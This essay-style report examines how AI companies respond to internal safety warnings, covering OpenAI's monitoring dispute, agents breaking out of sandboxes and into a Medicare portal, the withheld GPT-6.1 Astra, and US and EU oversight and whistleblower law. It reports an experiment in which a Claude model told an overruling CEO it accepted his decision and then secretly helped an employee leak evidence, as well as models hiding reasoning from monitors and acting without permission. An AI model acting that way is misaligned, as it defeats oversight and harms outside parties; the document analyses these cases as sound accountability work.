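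OpenAI's executives did reply to the employees, despite the word "ignored" in the headline. As reported, they said there was no time and did not claim that the monitoring was adequate.

The Times saw the employees' messages, so they almost certainly gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from two unnamed people who had reason to be angry. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. His statement does not contradict the employees' account of the exchange.

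A release date can be a good reason to refuse a request, because delay costs money and may hold up useful work. But an executive who relies on the schedule should also say how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. If the executive says, "Better monitoring would take ten days, and I think the chance of an escape is under one in a thousand," a colleague can dispute the estimate. The executives reportedly mentioned only the drawbacks of delay. The employees were complaining about monitoring, which a company can sometimes add while tests continue, so a long delay may not have been necessary.

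Later events suggest that the employees were right about the gap. OpenAI said in August that it was adding stronger monitoring across its development process. Earlier monitoring still might not have prevented the attack, because people who received the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

Pointing to competitors is a more complicated excuse. Fortune (2025) reported that a revised version of OpenAI's framework would allow the company to consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic. In the earlier example, a $50 million pause to avert an expected loss of $500 million was worthwhile above a probability of 10 per cent. Suppose a rival's public model already lets attackers do 80 per cent of that damage. The pause would then avert only $100 million, so it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 50 per cent.

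This argument applies only to harm that customers or thieves could cause with either model. A rival's model does not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of their sandbox, so competition did not address the concerns of the employees who wrote about monitoring, except as a reason to hurry. The framework also allows the exception only if OpenAI confirms that the danger has really changed and publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements. An executive who cites a competitor but will not put the comparison in writing is not using the exception as written.

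### When the chief executive has already decided

Someone has to make the final decision, and at OpenAI the chief executive has the power to accept a risk. "I have decided" is a legitimate answer if the person giving it had the authority and all the evidence. The engineer can check the evidence by asking which results the chief executive saw. If the decision came before her latest test, it does not cover that test. The answer is also evasive if the chief executive keeps the decision from directors who are entitled to review it.

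Researchers at Anthropic tested how an AI model would respond to such an answer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked as an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. It could read staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

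The researchers led Atlas to conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a model that the fictional company was about to release. Atlas raised the matter with the team, then e-mailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to make sure he had seen the full evidence. He replied that he had reviewed it and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, Jenny, and encouraged and helped her to leak it outside the company.

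None of this happened at Anthropic. In its post on the research, the company called the conduct "clear misaligned behaviour", but did not mention that the overruled chief executive was a version of Anthropic's own, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said that even if the model's motives were ethical, this was an example of AI out of control. He also asked who was accountable for the leak, since much of what led Jenny to act came from the AI.

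Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company called Ordinary Wisdom, warned against treating the simulation as a prediction of what Claude would do in a real workplace. He said that researchers can design such a scenario to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI models as very dangerous. The scenario favoured defiance because it included hints of a cover-up, access to the evidence and an instruction to do what was right even when that was hard. One constructed case can show that a model is capable of this behaviour, but not how often it would happen.

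Lynch's worry about control seems stronger than any lesson about whistleblowing. Atlas told the chief executive that the decision was his, then secretly worked against it. An executive who knows that an AI assistant might do this has reason to distrust all its warnings, including correct ones. An employee in Jenny's position should check the original test results herself before she acts, because an assistant that wants her to leak something may not be showing her everything.

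The fictional chief executive's reply was also poor. He said he had reviewed the evidence but, in the Bureau's account, did not explain why the conflicting results didn't worry him. If he had given a reason in writing, Jenny could have asked someone in the company whether it was sound.

### A review with no date

A review is the right response when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. But if the company keeps using the model during the review, it has in effect decided to carry on. The engineer should ask who is doing the review, when they will finish and what will happen to the model in the meantime.

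OpenAI's response in July was better than its wording suggested. OpenAI said it would take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework once it had completed its review. It gave no date for this or for the technical report it promised Nolan. But the company stopped using the model and published the report on 26 August, 36 days after it announced its involvement. An undated promise can be sincere, although nobody could have known in July that this one was.

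The order of the steps is harder to defend. OpenAI could have asked the Safety Advisory Group for a provisional judgement on the threshold within days, whereas a full account of how 1,200 agents behaved takes longer. If a company ties a narrow question to a large investigation, it can't answer the question until the whole investigation is finished.

### Questioning the messenger's motives

An executive may suspect that a warning comes from someone with a grudge, a rival project or a habit of predicting disaster. The executive can reasonably consider this if the warning depends on the person's judgement. Suppose one project in 20 is dangerous, and an employee objects to 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 60 per cent of safe ones. His objection raises the probability that a project is dangerous only from 5 to about 7 per cent. By comparison, one positive result on the test in the earlier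 example raised it from 5 to about 30 per cent.

An employee's record matters very little when somebody else can rerun the attack he logged. If the attack works again on a fresh copy of the software, his opinion of the project is irrelevant. The executive can fairly ask about his motives while also sending the evidence to someone neutral, but asking about motives and doing nothing with the evidence is evasion. OpenAI's security chief criticised Hacktron's researchers at first, but OpenAI still paid for their finding.

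A company may also have a genuine complaint against the person who gave the warning, for example that she shared a confidential file. It can investigate that separately. If the same person decides both how to discipline her and whether her finding is true, she and her colleagues will reasonably doubt both decisions.

### The deaf effect

Many leaders who brush off a warning are not hiding anything. Researchers who study failing software projects call it the "deaf effect" when decision-makers hear a report of trouble and continue as before. It differs from the MUM effect, in which the messenger keeps quiet.

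*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played a manager deciding whether to continue a software project after someone reported that it was in trouble. When the person reporting the problem was more credible, participants treated the bad news as more relevant and were less willing to continue the project.

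Credibility comes partly from a person's role. Reporting trouble is an internal auditor's job, so a manager has less reason to wonder why the auditor is speaking up. But auditors can also seem like adversaries. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) compared internal auditors whom the manager saw as partners in the project with those the manager saw as opponents. People were more inclined to heed a warning from a partner.

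These experiments show the direction of an effect better than its size. The participants had no career or money at stake in the imaginary projects, while a chief executive who has promised investors a new model has both at stake. A failing software project mostly wastes the company's own money, whereas a dangerous model can harm people outside the company. The possibility of such harm might make an executive listen more carefully or make the warning harder to believe.

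If the results carry over to AI companies, a safety officer who appears only before a launch, to object, will find it harder to be heard than one who has worked with the team for months. But the officer who has worked with the team may be more reluctant to damage the relationship. Companies could have someone close to the project deliver the warning and someone with no ties to the project check that it hasn't been softened.

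Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) distinguishes challenging suggestions, which aim to change how an organisation does things, from supportive ones, which aim to preserve existing practices. Across three studies, managers rated employees who made challenging suggestions as worse performers than those who made supportive ones, and endorsed their ideas less. Managers also saw them as more threatening and less loyal, which helped to explain the lower ratings and weaker endorsement.

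A request to stop a project is bound to be challenging, but the engineer has some choice about what she asks the company to change. She could propose a stricter rule for this kind of model, which would challenge existing practice. Or she could say, "Our framework requires safeguards for a model at this level, and we have not checked whether this one is at that level." She would then be asking the company to keep a promise it has already made. Both requests could lead to the same pause, but the second also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers expected before Challenger.

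Presenting a warning as supportive can go too far. If the engineer praises the project at length and mentions the attacks near the end, she may keep her manager's goodwill while he misses the danger. She can state the finding bluntly and be supportive only in what she asks for.

### Employees who think executives are out of touch

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

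Multiple employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills does not say how many made this complaint, and the figure of two dozen applies to the report as a whole. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Executives at both companies have publicly said similar things about the danger. Sam Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The employees may therefore be objecting to what leaders do about particular models. Leaders can easily agree that AI is dangerous, because agreeing does not commit anyone to stopping anything soon.

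In their replies to Mills, the companies also described actions they had taken. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a recent model to allow for more security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". These replies are more useful than a general assurance because an employee with access can check whether training really started late and what changed in the meantime.

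It is hard to judge from anonymous remarks whether the executives were out of touch. An employee may see results that never reach the executives, or the executives may know about a safeguard she hasn't heard of. The complaint that they are out of touch also gives them nothing specific to answer. Anyone who believes it could ask an executive what a particular result from one model means. The answer would show whether staff failed to pass the result on or the executive knows about it and disagrees about what it means, which they could then debate.

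### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Some warnings do stop a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the evidence came from the company's own researchers, who raised concerns during internal testing. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also attributes the concerns to researchers.

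Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain said OpenAI decided not to launch the model because it did not quite meet the company's bar for safety and alignment. The public accounts do not name the researchers or the person who made the final decision.

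OpenAI gave something up by making this decision. The company's annual developer conference, where it had often launched new products, was the next day, and the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It was also under heavy pressure to show restraint after a summer of incidents, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the decision.

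Altman later played the problem down. According to *Άλτμαν*, Reporter.gr's Greek report of his CNBC interview, he said that the model had been slightly worse in some safety evaluations, that there was no big, frightening risk, and that the decision was more a matter of extra caution. The company had already acted, so his opinion of the severity did no harm. If he had given it as a reason to launch, he would have been deflecting the warning in a familiar way.

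The researchers in this case probably had an easier task than the two employees who e-mailed about monitoring. They had test results for a model with a known predecessor, so they could show that it had got worse. A launch was weeks or days away, and everyone knew that somebody had to approve it. The two employees were asking executives to change how the company ran its tests before any incident had forced the issue. The Hugging Face attack came between the two cases, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI now responds better to warnings in general or only to better-documented ones.

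The GPT-6.1 Astra case did not involve a concealed capability either. The people in charge of safety knew about the problem and explained it to reporters. The public accounts don't suggest that the researchers had to get past a manager who wanted to bury their results. Holding back a release also doesn't determine how the company uses the model internally.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company that can shelve one model without outside approval can release the next one the same way. The objection would stand even if OpenAI's executives listened carefully to every warning.

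### Making a warning harder to deflect

A company can agree in advance how it will respond to warnings, before anyone knows which project the response will harm. The evidence for the measures below is mostly indirect, coming from the cases above and from research on other organisations. Each measure fails in some circumstances.

Fixing a threshold beforehand prevents leaders from adjusting it to suit a model they already want to keep. Doing so helped little in the July dispute, because people could not agree on what the threshold's wording meant. A company could reduce this problem by listing a few hypothetical cases with each threshold and saying whether each would cross it. "An agent breaks into one outside company over a weekend, using a new flaw in our own software" would have been a useful case to settle in 2025. The company also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating a model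 as over the threshold until the Safety Advisory Group decides otherwise.

A fixed threshold is stronger if work stops automatically when a model fails. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. An executive who wants to proceed after a failure then has to act, whereas the executives in the e-mail case only had to leave things as they were. This safeguard works only if the test detects the danger, and an alignment test may not reveal a new ability to attack substations.

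The engineer can ask for a written answer with reasons and a date, so that the executive has to commit to a reply that others can check later. A useful answer to her memo might be "I think the flaw was in the training data. Security will search for it by Thursday at 5 p.m., and the model stays offline until then." But lawyers may advise executives to write as little as possible, or an executive may not answer. A company can require that an unanswered warning go automatically to a named director when the deadline passes. Without such a rule, the engineer can state in her memo whom she will contact next and when.

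Sending a warning to a second recipient helps most when the first has a personal reason to reject it, but much less if both have the same reason. Two executives responsible for the same release date, for example, may both say there is no time. The head of safety and a director with no part in the launch therefore make a stronger pair than the head of safety and the head of product. The second recipient should also get the original memo, because a summary by the first would be shaped by that person's reason to reject the warning.

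Independent replication is the best answer to "the test was flawed", and it makes the messenger's motives much less important. It would have done little for the employees who wrote about monitoring, because the reported reply was about the schedule and did not dispute the facts. Replication can also become a way to delay, since a company that demands another test after every positive result can keep testing until the product is out. The two sides should agree before the second test on what each result would mean, including what happens if the test is inconclusive.

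A record of dissent does little to change the decision, because an executive can write "objection noted" and carry on. The record is more useful later, when a director asks what the staff thought or when new evidence arrives and somebody needs to know who predicted it. It should include the objection in the dissenter's own words, the reason for overruling it and an event that would reopen the question. For example, if an engineer's objection said "stop if Model K breaks into a second kind of system", and the model did so the following month, whoever ran that test would know what to do without having to persuade anyone again.

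## When regulators raise the matter with the company

An employee who has no one left to tell inside the company can go to a regulator, which may be able to put the same question to the company's leaders and require an answer by a legal deadline. But a regulator has no daily access to the company's records, so it first has to learn that the capability exists.

### What companies have to report

SB 53 requires companies to send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). The assessments matter more for unreleased models. A large developer must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable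 schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A summary can contain only what the company has assessed. If a manager has told the Safety Advisory Group that a result was an artefact, the state will probably receive the same mistake a few weeks later. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, add that developers do not have to report the specifics of a risk, or update an assessment when they discover a new risk. They think the OES could help by specifying what an assessment must contain. It could start by asking for a list of every model in internal use, including those the company decided not to assess. A manager who wanted to hide a model would then have to get a false list past whoever signs it.

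Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been a reportable incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident: harm after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The public accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether they did is debatable.

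Auditors could tell a regulator what the company has missed, but SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Ganz and Koch say that lawmakers cut whistleblower protections for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute, and that a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from reporting to a regulator. A company could solve this by adding one sentence to its contracts that lets evaluators make such reports.

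### Who can safely tell a regulator

The California Attorney General's Office invites anyone with information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, or similar ones, to contact it online (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It also runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority for possible investigation.

California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. Only covered employees, whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must be specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk, and they can report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. For these reports, the Attorney General is a safer recipient than the OES, which receives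 the companies' own risk summaries but is not a listed recipient.

The engineer with the substation finding may not be able to use the second protection, because Model K wrote its attacks at her request. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large, because the definition requires a lack of meaningful human oversight. She could argue that a model given only a general goal lacks that oversight, but she would be risking her job on an untested argument. She would be safer reporting that the advisory group's summary misdescribed her result and that this violated the company's published framework. A colleague who came across the logs while fixing a server would also be protected if he made the same report, even though he is probably not a covered employee.

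Neither rule clearly covers a contractor who ran the same test. The Institute suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees.

European law protects more people. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, former staff and job applicants, provided they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can go straight to an authority, which should normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the authority does not act in time, or there is an imminent danger to the public, the directive can protect someone who goes public. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without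 technically violating them, but the directive does not cover dangers unconnected to any EU rule.

Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders who find no expert authority at home might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel. An engineer in San Francisco should be careful about relying on this channel, because she could end up without protection in either the EU or California. A European court can't easily make a Californian employer give her job back, and it is unclear whether a foreign regulator counts as a "government agency" under California's law.

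The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap for Americans. It would cover contractors and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. The bill has apparently not come to a vote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

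| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | California's Attorney General or a federal authority |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | No | Any government agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| EU directive, through Article 87 | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | National authorities and the AI Office |
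| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Federal regulators and Congress |

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office supervises these models. The office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission can then send a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or the office needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending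 the office an alert.

If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. Companies that ignore a request or give misleading answers face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much weaker against a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that. The Commission could argue that the Act covers an internal model if the company relies on it to provide a product to customers. That argument would be harder to make for a model used only for experiments, which may be true of Model K until Friday afternoon.

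The Act also does not say who at the company has to read a request. Lawyers can answer it, although the company remains responsible for what they say. A chief executive who has hidden a finding from the board may be able to have the legal department reply without any director seeing the request. The AI Office could reduce this risk by sending a copy of the request to the chair of the board's safety committee and asking which directors had read the answer.

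### The Attorney General's subpoena and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, as part of a wider inquiry that began with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesman told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

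The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, he says, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report in Sài Gòn Giải Phóng that relays NBC News. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

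The state has an interest in making OpenAI look obstructive, and no judge has ruled on who is right. The figure of 80 is still useful because it comes from the company. Investigators had learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had, but lacked the details to tell which were serious.

The lawsuit might also give the Attorney General a way to act on dangers that break no AI law. The Institute for Law & AI says that he has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A covered employee could therefore properly report a dangerous model to the state and find that neither office can order a remedy. The two laws named on the complaint's first page are California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. A condition that endangers the public can be a public nuisance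 even if no safety rule prohibits it. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If the court accepts that careless testing of a model is a nuisance, future attorneys general will not need to find that a developer broke its safety framework before they act.

Other states are also going to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

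A lawsuit makes it hard for directors to claim they never heard of the problem, which also matters for their duty of oversight under Delaware law. Bonta named both OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. But he sued four months after the attack. To get a decision by Friday, an engineer would need an emergency court order, and a judge would want evidence as strong as the memo's to the head of safety, probably with the engineer's sworn statement.

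Legislators can ask about anything, including a danger that breaks no law. A senator's letter has no legal force, but a committee of Congress can issue a subpoena. A foreign parliament has less power over an American executive, as Australia found when it invited Sam Altman to explain how an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one government health body and failed, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

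Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI's security team |
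| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody at the agency reads the email that day |
| 11 September | The agency finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14–15 September | The team tests the portal and confirms the flaw | The agency's technology executives |
| About 19 September | The news leaves the agency | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials |
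| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testifies | |

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to email the Australian government, which took another nine days to pass the email up.

Australia could have lost its evidence during those delays, because many organisations automatically delete old computer logs. If the portal had deleted its logs after 60 days (an invented figure), they would still have existed when OpenAI recorded the breach but would have been gone by the time the company told the agency.

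OpenAI made the email's urgency easier to miss by sending it to an address where members of the public report security flaws and by describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". The text did explain that a model had already used the flaw to read program files and create a test file on the server, which was the more urgent news. But the staff handled it as a possible flaw that they had to confirm, which took until 15 September.

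Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said people had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

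Neither explanation identifies who decided to wait. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says that "OpenAI" learned of the breach in August, and the tabled documents mention only its security team. The public accounts don't give the date when Altman, Kwon or any director learned of it. Altman declined to testify. The leadership must have known by late September, when the Australian prime minister announced the breaches, but that was about six weeks after the security team recorded this one.

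OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, in the middle of that gap. If the executives who approved the report already knew about the Medicare breach, they let another 15 days pass without telling a foreign government that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health portal. If they did not know, the finding had not gone beyond the security team, much like the information about the message board in June. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two failures would need different remedies.

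More is known about the Australian side because a senator asked for the government's messages and a minister released them. The messages show that Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, alerted its other technology executives on 14 September. Parliament had no equivalent messages from OpenAI, but members could still have asked Kwon what date he first heard, who told him and whether the board knew. Any inquiry with a witness from the company should ask those questions.

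OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties before it fully understands an incident. Kwon told the committee that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is encouraging, but the company was already in trouble over its delays in the same country. Australia is considering a law that would require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. The law should count the reporting period from when anyone at the company discovers the breach. If the period begins only once the company has confirmed the breach, a security team could spend a month confirming it without missing a deadline.

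### Written findings for bank directors

Bank examiners in the United States write up a serious weakness as a "matter requiring attention", which is a standard way to make sure that the bank's leaders know about it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has told its examiners to describe the problem, its cause, what could happen if the bank does nothing, and how to correct it. Examiners also record management's commitment to fix it, with dates and the names of those responsible. Under its 2013 guidance, the Federal Reserve sent its findings to the bank's board or a senior board committee, which had to reply in writing with a timetable.

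An AI regulator could send the same kind of letter about Model K. It would address the letter to the chair of the safety committee and ask for the following by a fixed date: the full test results, the name of the person who approved the advisory group's summary, and the board's decision on whether work may continue. A director who signs the reply can't later claim not to have been told about the model. The regulator could also keep the finding confidential, as bank supervisors do.

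The practice has been changing, so anyone copying the 2013 version should check it first. In 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed sending most findings to managers, and sending the board only those that concerned governance or that managers had failed to fix. That is sensible for routine weaknesses, but it would be a mistake for concealed capabilities, because the managers may be the ones concealing them.

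In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that examiners issue these findings only for violations of banking law or for imprudent practices that could materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund, which would be a higher bar. The same month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. An AI regulator would have to define material danger by harm to the public rather than to the company's finances, because a model that can black out a city mainly endangers people outside the company.

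Written findings also fail if nobody enforces them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The review found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank's leaders act.

The biggest difference is that bank examiners can look for problems themselves. They have regular access to a bank's records, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them full-time. An AI regulator that depends on company summaries and tips from staff will not know what to put in the letter. Supervisors can also threaten a bank's charter, which it needs to operate, whereas a frontier developer needs no comparable licence to train a model.

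### Protecting the source and the evidence

A regulator can expose its source by asking too specific a question. Suppose four people know that Model K succeeded in three runs out of ten. If the Attorney General asks about "the three successful attacks on 2 and 3 March", the company knows that one of those four talked. He could instead ask for every cybersecurity test of every unreleased model since January. If 150 people know that such tests exist, the company can infer little from the request about who prompted it. He could also send the same request to several developers, so that none of them can be sure anyone inside made a report.

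The timing can still reveal who she is, especially if she complained internally the week before. The investigator should ask her whom she has already told, and whether her account includes anything only she knows. He should not quote or attach her memo, because someone at the company may recognise the wording. The EU directive forbids authorities to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff handling the case without her explicit consent. There is an exception for some investigations and court proceedings, but even then authorities normally have to warn her first.

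Vague requests protect the source, but they take longer to answer and let a company hide one important result among thousands. An investigator can avoid this by first asking for an index of all the models and tests, then choosing Model K and a few others from it. If Model K is missing, he has evidence of concealment that does not come from the engineer. When the danger is only days away, there may not be time for this, and the engineer should have a say in how much of her anonymity to give up for speed.

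Regulators also need to protect the evidence before the company knows what they suspect. Investigators usually start with a preservation letter, which tells the company to keep specified records. Anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. California treats deliberate destruction of evidence as a misdemeanour, so the threat is smaller in a state inquiry.

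A preservation letter requires the general counsel to tell staff to stop deleting records, which also warns whoever is hiding the model. The regulator can ask that the security team copy the logs and switch off automatic deletion before anyone on the project hears about the letter. It should send this request to both the general counsel and a director, in case one of them is involved. It can also seek copies from outsiders, such as the company's cloud provider, a testing partner or the victim of a break-in. If the engineer recorded a hash of her logs, the investigator can check whether the copy the company hands over matches the one she saw.

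None of this works well if the regulator can't understand the evidence. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert could sort tips and request the right files, but rerunning Model K's tests would require several experts and a secure place to work.

### Does the White House Accord help?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of principles. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

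The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the accord, each company will also designate an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from" the auditors and the teams running the controls, and to make sure that someone fixes what they find.

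That last promise would help warnings reach a company's directors. If the company carries it out as written, an auditor who discovered Model K could take the finding to them without going through the chief executive. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, so the promise may change little there.

The Accord gives a regulator much less. The quoted terms don't include any government body among those who report to the committee, and they don't require the company to name the committee's members or answer letters. A regulator can address a letter to "the independent committee designated under the Accord", but the company could pass it to the legal department. The Accord also doesn't define "independent". At Google, the obvious board is that of its parent company, Alphabet, which has many other things to oversee.

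The auditors might not tell a regulator anything either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator, and their contract will probably determine whom the evaluator may tell.

The Accord also provides no power to compel an answer. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves room for turning its steps into law later. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say how it would work. For now, a federal official can require an answer from one of the boards only under some other law.

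The Accord may be more useful to prosecutors than its wording suggests. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If a company tells customers that an independent committee receives every auditor's report, and an employee can show that the committee never received one about a dangerous model, a state attorney general could argue that the statement was deceptive. No court has decided whether a promise in the Accord can support such a case. The attorney general would also have to learn that the report never arrived, most likely from an employee or the auditor.
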